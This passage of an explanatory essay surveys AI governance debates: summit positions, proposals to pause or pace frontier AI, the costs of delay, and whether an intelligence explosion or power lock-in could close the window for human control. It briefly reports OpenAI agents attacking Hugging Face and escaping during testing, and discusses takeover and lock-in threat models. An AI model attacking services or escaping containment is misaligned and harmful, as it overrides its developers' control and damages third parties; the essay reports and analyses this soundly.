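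The table lists the main versions of the claim from these meetings. If a version's proponents didn't name a closing event, the table gives the one their proposals imply, if any.

| Meeting | Who had to act | Task | Closing event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, Asilomar, 2009 | AI researchers | Study nearer problems and reassure the public | None | None |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | AI researchers and donors | Do safety research before the capabilities arrive | Human-level AI | Most guesses before 2060 |
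| Asilomar, 2017 | Competing developers | Cooperate on safety and control self-improving AI | A careless race (implied) | None |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Governments and leading companies | Understand the risks and test models | Release of a dangerous model (implied) | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Sixteen companies | Set risk thresholds and stay below them | A model crossing a threshold | Plans due by February 2025 |
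| Paris, 2025: Vance | The United States and its companies | Build, and avoid heavy regulation | Loss of the lead (implied) | None |
| Paris, 2025: Amodei | Governments, especially democracies | Prepare for very capable AI | Arrival of such AI (implied) | 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Security Council, 2025: Guterres | All UN members | Agree rules, above all for weapons | Not stated | Weapons ban by 2026 |
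| New Delhi, 2026 | Governments | Spread access to AI and its benefits | A few countries and firms deciding for everyone (implied) | None in the declaration |
| Security Council, 2026: Amodei and Bengio | Governments and companies | Common tests, incident reports, a change of course | Loss of human control | None, but "now" |
| US-China talks, 2026 | The two governments | Warn each other and keep humans in military decisions | An incident that escalates (implied) | None |

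## Proposals to gain time: pauses and pacing

Most people at these meetings took the event that would close the window as given and argued about how to prepare for it, but others have tried to postpone it. If the window closes when somebody builds an AI that people can't control, and developers take two years longer to build it, everyone has two more years to act.

The proposals differ mainly in what would end the restraint. In a fixed pause, developers stop for a stated period and then carry on, whatever they have learned. In a conditional halt, they stop until someone has shown that it is safe to continue, which might take a year or might never happen. With pacing, they keep going, but more slowly than they could. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach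 a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless the driver can switch the engine off. Under pacing, AI development could therefore continue at today's speed, which some people already find alarming.

### A six-month pause, 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and researchers could keep improving existing models. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk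 and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

No leading company paused. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The letter may have helped bring governments to Bletchley Park that autumn, but it didn't delay any model its signatories were worried about.

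Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. A week later, he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, opposed the pause. He saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and he thought governments would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they didn't understand.

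Other critics worried about an "overhang", in which the capacity to train more powerful models builds up during a pause. Suppose the computing power that a company can usefully put into a single training run doubles every six months, through a combination of better chips, bigger data centres and more efficient methods. If that growth continues during a six-month pause, the first company to resume can go straight to the model it would have been training by then anyway. The pause would have removed only the models in between and the chance to learn from them. This objection is weaker against a longer pause, or one that also limits hardware, and it assumes that companies don't need the intermediate models to build the later ones.

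### Conditions instead of a fixed period, 2025

In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI systems must never do, or people must never do with them, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. They wrote that governments had to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Possible red lines included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human permission.

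Under the 2025 call, developers could keep training larger models as long as none of them crossed a line, so it did not amount to a general halt. In Seoul, sixteen companies had already promised to stay below thresholds they chose themselves, whereas the signatories of the 2025 call wanted governments to set the thresholds.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which did demand a halt. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Bengio signed this statement too, along with his fellow neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

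The second statement avoids one weakness of the 2023 letter, since a halt that lasts until the work is done can't end too early. But it's hard to see how scientists could reach a consensus that a machine is safe when nobody has built one like it. They could study weaker systems and argue that the results carry over. Someone who thinks such results never carry over is in effect proposing a permanent ban. It's also hard to say where the prohibition would begin, because companies approach superintelligence by improving ordinary products.

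Some people want to go further than the statement. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on developing frontier AI, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the American congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

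### The employees' statement, July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. The software developer Manton Reece, who quotes the passage in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), found it hard to take seriously. He said a pause is convenient for a company that already has billions of dollars coming in. Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

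In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,386. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

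They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, so the government could do everything they requested and AI might still advance at full speed. Their reasoning resembles Anna Salamon's in 2009: if the tools take years to develop, people have to start before they know whether they will need them.

The signatories included senior figures such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

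Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had suggested a simpler scheme in June, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everybody else could use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, and that power would spread instead of concentrating. But a company in second place could use the best model to build a better one, and the frontier would have moved after all. (Howard himself opposed slowing AI down. His point was that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its stated worries.)

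### Amodei's plan, September 2026

Amodei had previously opposed slowing down, and as recently as January 2026 his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained that the proposals of 2023 had made little sense to him because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match what people want, seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

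This is a good answer about laboratory research, but other work didn't have to wait for better models. Lawmakers could have spent the time on rules for testing and licensing, and the companies could have started on the tools that their own employees said were still missing three years later.

Two things had changed his mind. First, he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believed a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared one might exist within 6 to 12 months.

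He proposed three steps. The first was for each frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access similar to that of employees. They might come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, they would have their own desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings. A New Indian Express column, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, adds that the company would keep a "narrow" power to redact. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Such access doesn't slow anything by itself, but outsiders need something like it to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

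In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. CzechCrunch describes checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that could escape ordinary containment would need a certificate before the company went further. Competitors who agree to limit their progress may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the American government to oversee the talks and grant an exemption.

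The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express lists four levels of coordination, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. The column objects that nobody can measure that speed from outside. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

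Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time for alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to run their laboratories more carefully, work out what happens inside models, and test them for longer. He also wanted time for public debate about how society should use AI. He argued that researchers would now have something to study, as they hadn't in 2023, because current models were an almost endless source of insight into how alignment goes wrong.

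### The sequel, November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation but still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits were great, and that he believed developers could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but Anthropic alone would make that judgement.

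Common Dreams and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe what the principles would require:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models, and a regulator could block one that was too dangerous.
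3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each frontier company.
4. A company would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing the frontier further.

The fourth principle deals directly with the intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's calculation from the 1990s, infinitely many doublings of speed fitted into four years. A 60-day wait between generations would allow at most about six a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the machines think. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and a company might make many small improvements that don't count as a new model.

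Anthropic already applies a shorter version to itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. That wait would still allow 26 generations a year, so by itself it would do little to slow the company, but it gives people two weeks to examine each model.

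Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company now trained sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

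The six-week delay was less than a quarter as long as the pause that Amodei had thought pointless in 2023, and smaller-scale research continued throughout. He still called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone can make its own next model safer, but it may not postpone the closing event at all.

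### How companies and governments replied

Altman answered the September essay on the day it appeared. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give outsiders more time to prepare for misuse, but it would do nothing about systems that escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents had, and it would leave the companies with much better AI than anyone else.

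Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing" but warned against concentrating oversight in a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He said that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. Critics including Dave Karpf objected that companies should not be the ones setting the pace, as did *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

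Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a way to measure progress that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November. The measure is perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to push the score below a set level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI gave scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. (Perplexity in the usual sense can't fall below 1, so these figures must use some other scale.) Pachocki didn't name a first limit. He admitted that the score doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing it. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter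 than people a superintelligence could become.

Trump refused to slow down. He called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI wins", and described the warnings as a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. Later in September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and shut China out of global governance. That was an easy conclusion to draw because Amodei supported chip controls, and so was trying to keep China behind while asking it to cooperate on safety.

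Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the plan was too weak. He supported independent audits and praised the commitment to evaluators, but he doubted that the audits would constrain companies, because a company could write its risk reports to satisfy only the letter of the law. He also wrote that the laboratories were not giving evaluators everything that employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. He argued that Anthropic, by leading the field to set an example, makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He asked Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The fear that China will win the race is no reason to reject a pause that includes China, so if Amodei would still refuse, he must be relying on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that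 developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz found no argument for that confidence in the essay.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He thought development should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

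### What delay costs

Early in his career, Yudkowsky complained that about 150,000 people die every day while the world waits for superintelligence. Anyone who proposes a delay has to explain why it is worth those deaths.

Nick Bostrom estimated a much larger loss from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Even on cautious assumptions, he calculated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose about 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should care above all about safety, because galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources are usable for a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of what the future could contain, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

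This result depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted in the same paper that speed matters much more to someone who counts only people already alive, because they will die during a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he deliberately considered only the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but would live for about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. Building it would then increase average life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe were above about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

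That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Some rough numbers show the effect of a delay. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, those who die during a one-year delay lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the delay is worth it for people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A two-year delay that reduced the risk from 20 to 15 per cent would easily be worth it. A fifty-year moratorium would not be, even if it removed the risk completely, assuming half of today's people died before it ended. Someone who also counts future generations would readily accept the fifty years.

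This argument depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only ten years to most lives, or if weaker AI could find most of the same cures, people alive today would lose far less by waiting. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can make the second point because they would still allow ordinary medical AI.

For many of the parameter values Bostrom tried in his more detailed models, the best course was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he described as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Like Amodei, he thinks a delay is worth most when researchers have a very capable system. But that is also when a company has the most to gain from continuing and the most to lose if a rival continues while it pauses.

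### When extra time helps

In Salamon's argument, if the safety work takes W years and a closing event is T years away, the chance of finishing the work before the event is P(W < T). Delaying the event by D years raises that chance to P(W < T + D).

Suppose that safety work needs three more years, and that the opportunity to shape advanced AI is equally likely to end at any time in the next five. The chance of finishing the work in time is 40 per cent. Delaying that end by eighteen months raises the chance to 70 per cent. If the slowdown also sets safety researchers back nine months, for example because they have fewer new models to study, the chance is 55 per cent. If they spend all eighteen months on something else, it stays at 40 per cent.

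If the work instead takes fifteen years, an extra year or two would not be enough, and only a delay of more than ten years would help. Amodei and Lifland disagree in roughly this way. Both think that time is valuable, but Amodei hopes that one or two more years would achieve a great deal, while Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Neither has a reliable way to estimate W.

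Lifland's colleagues propose using a short delay to arrange a longer one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check the figures. Companies would then move some of that computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a lasting agreement.

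A delay can also let others catch up, but if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind American ones, so a year's delay looks long enough to lose the lead if they keep their pace. They are that close partly because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

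ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on how the Americans slow down. Restricting computing power or automated research would probably shrink their lead but not eliminate it. If they only released finished models later, the lead might stay the same or even grow, because Chinese companies would also get each model later. But delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so it gains no time against an intelligence explosion that starts there.

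Whether China would want to catch up is a separate question. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the size of the lead, the winner's gains and how bad a loss of control would be, both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being the only one. The leader may also pause while the other side sprints to overtake it. In the model, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, telling Beijing about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might do more to make a slowdown safe than further export controls would. A model this simple can't predict what the Chinese government will do, and chip controls may still be useful if China races anyway.

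The United States could probably delay for some months on its own without losing its lead. It would need China's agreement for the many years that Lifland wants, since no estimate of the US lead is nearly that long.

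## Whether the window will close

The benefits of delaying AI outweigh the harms only if people would otherwise lose their ability to shape it, and most of those who propose a delay assume they would. This could happen in at least four ways. AI could improve faster than people can correct its mistakes. Some group could entrench its values or its power. The chips, methods and models could spread so widely that no government could restrain their use. Or people could adopt laws and technical standards early on that are too hard to change later.

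Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A government might lose track of who owns AI chips even if AI improves slowly, and a dictator might entrench himself with AI that is no smarter than a person.

### An explosion too fast to correct

Anna Salamon argued in 2009 that the change might be sudden, but she had no measurements to support this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) provides some. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, and Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after the main training add another factor of three.

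For example, suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1, and that human research grows by 5 per cent a year while AI research grows tenfold. After two years, AI does 100 units and people do 110, so the total has only about doubled. A year later, AI does 1,000 units, and the total has grown more than fivefold since the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth of this kind would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

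"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" presents a thought experiment in which the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 arrive ten times as fast, but people still think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a far riskier course. In the thought experiment, people lose leverage because decisions arrive faster than they can make them well. This claim is milder than Vinge's hard takeoff of 100 hours and needs less evidence.

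In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up all the others. Chips and power stations run into physical limits, and performance tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

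Yudkowsky's four-year calculation from the 1990s offers a simple test of this objection, because he assumed that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. The researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes k/2 times as long. If k is 1.5, the doublings take eight years in total. If k is 2, every doubling takes two years, like the first, and there is no explosion. If k is 3, progress slows down.

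Chip density doubled roughly 21 times over the period in Thorstad's example. An 18-fold increase over 21 doublings makes k about 1.15, which would lengthen Yudkowsky's four years to about 4.7. Returns falling at that rate wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but returns in AI research may fall faster than they did for chips.

Thorstad's point about slow steps is stronger. If a tenth of the time each improvement takes is spent building factories or waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten that tenth, then even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole process only ten times faster. That would still fit a century of progress into a decade. So Thorstad could be right that there will be no singularity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right that institutions won't keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect bottlenecks, with mathematics and computer science moving much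 faster than drug development or particle physics.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anything so abrupt will happen. They call AI "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal, rather than something like a separate species. They expect its largest effects to take decades.

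Their reason is that a better model is only the start of a process, which Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps write code. Early users try it out, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of it. The last stage took decades for electricity, because factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around it.

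If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have many chances to correct their mistakes. A hospital that adopts a bad diagnostic tool can drop it before most other hospitals have bought one, and a legislature can watch what happens and amend the law. People's ability to shape AI might still decline, but it would do so gradually.

They defended this view several times in 2025. In May they published "AGI is not a milestone", subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. In July they asked whether AI might slow science, since researchers can produce more without making more progress. They published a guide to their whole position in September. In November they wrote a joint statement with some of their opponents, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Both sides agreed that if developers built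 and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone will have such a system soon, and less about what it would do.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. That seems logically right, because a gradual start doesn't rule out an abrupt change later, just as water warms gradually before it boils. But the argument still needs a positive reason to expect an abrupt change, and the best candidate is AI that improves AI.

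The argument from slow adoption is also weakest in the case of an intelligence explosion. A hospital has to persuade doctors, insurers and regulators before it can rely on a new system, but an AI company can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way inside a few companies while other organizations were still arranging to buy the systems.

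### AI doing AI research

By 2026 the companies were publishing figures on how far this had gone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the company's newly merged code at over 80 per cent in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

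All of these figures come from companies that profit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figures are also better measures of the volume of work than of progress. If the 26 per cent took no time and people did the rest at the old pace, the work as a whole would go about 35 per cent faster. If the share were 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last tasks people still do, and these may be the hardest to automate.

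Some evidence suggests that AI research still needs people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's AI intern. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

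Anyone who expected in 2024 that AI would contribute little to AI research was wrong. The rejected papers still give some support to the view that judgement will remain a bottleneck, though there are only two case studies and the models have improved since. The evidence makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote, but it does not show that AI progress is already self-reinforcing. That would require evidence that improvements between models are growing larger or arriving sooner because of the AI's own work, rather than because companies are spending more.

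### Locking in values or power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Past regimes have all eventually fallen or changed beyond recognition, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. This is a reason to doubt that anything done now could settle the distant future, but they argue that AGI could remove the things that have made institutions unstable.

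Such an institution would first need a record of what its founders wanted. A written constitution is a poor one, since nobody can ask its drafters about problems they never imagined. The founders could instead store an AI that understands their intentions in detail. Digital copies needn't decay either. If each of three copies of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies in different places prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

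The institution would also need staff who stay loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. AI officials might change their goals as they learn, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest regularly restarting an untouched copy of the original system and asking it to judge the others' actions. Several copies with slightly different experiences could also vote, which would cancel out random drift. If the institution still couldn't rule out a change of values, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that might cause one, including most philosophy.

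Finally, nobody else must be able to overthrow the institution. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else and watch for anyone building weapons or a rival state, which might leave aliens as its worst remaining threat.

The three acknowledge that their argument is about what is feasible, not what will happen. They are fairly sure that information could be stored, but less sure that anyone could keep the AI officials loyal. They also point out that if people never learn to align AI and keep building more of it anyway, the likely alternative is a world run by AI systems that nobody chose, and that could be permanent too.

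MacAskill takes the argument further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that rulers can start entrenching themselves before they have the technology for permanent control. If a world government can secure its power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

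Whether rulers can keep power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose the first stage of their rule lasts a decade, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage. They then have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, and that chance keeps shrinking as more stages pass. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, their chance of keeping power levels off at about 81 per cent, however long they continue. The first decade then carries more risk than all the later stages combined. Opponents who wait until the means of permanent rule appear will have missed the best time to resist.

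MacAskill thinks this speed may already be possible. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future is, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument on his blog, Cold Takes, but admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He cited Riedel's notes, an early attempt to fill that gap. The longer treatment by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg that is awkward for the lock-in argument. It suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people didn't age, since most dictators lose power for other reasons.

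Dominance is probably the weakest part of the argument, which requires either a group that is already stronger than all its rivals combined or rivals who can each defend themselves indefinitely. MacAskill expects a dominant power mainly because an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. If AI develops as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, rivals have time to catch up, and much of the case for a worldwide lock-in fails. A single country could still lock in its own government if it could keep its neighbours out.

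### Early choices that later people inherit

People can also lose leverage without an intelligence explosion or a dictator, because it is easier to build on existing arrangements than to replace them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response to Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 request for advice on AI policy, uses the internet as its example.

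The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers had warned about the security of computer systems since at least the 1970s, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of 544,000 dollars. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but policymakers kept responding to one incident at a time. By 2002 the network had grown from a defence project into a commercial system with far more users and companies, and the basic weaknesses had become part of its underlying structure. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to govern AI well "may not remain open indefinitely".

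They don't claim that the two cases are the same. AI developers can test a system in isolation and have more control over who uses it. The internet is also a better example of a mistake that is hard to fix than of an irreversible one, since engineers later added encryption to most web traffic, though with considerable effort. Bommasani and colleagues themselves list seat belts among the successes of regulation, and American law didn't require them in new cars until 1968, some sixty years after the Model T. The historical record supports the claim that early choices make later ones harder, but we can't tell from it how often change becomes impractical.

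A common view is that only alignment matters now. If developers fail at it, nothing else will help, and if they succeed, an aligned superintelligence can sort out the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. There is little point, for example, in spending decades searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it in months. But they identify several kinds of decision that people can't leave until later.

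Some problems arise before the superintelligence that is supposed to solve them. For example, a group inside a government or an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize power. A later, more capable system couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would own it.

Other decisions set precedents. Countries are now negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Treaties and institutions can also take years to negotiate, even with good advice. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, and those in office when a superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

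Their most interesting example is a bargain that works only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could agree that whichever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, as long as the first fifth of the world's resources is worth more to it than the last fifth. After the race, the winner no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but as it becomes clearer who could do it, those people will start to object.

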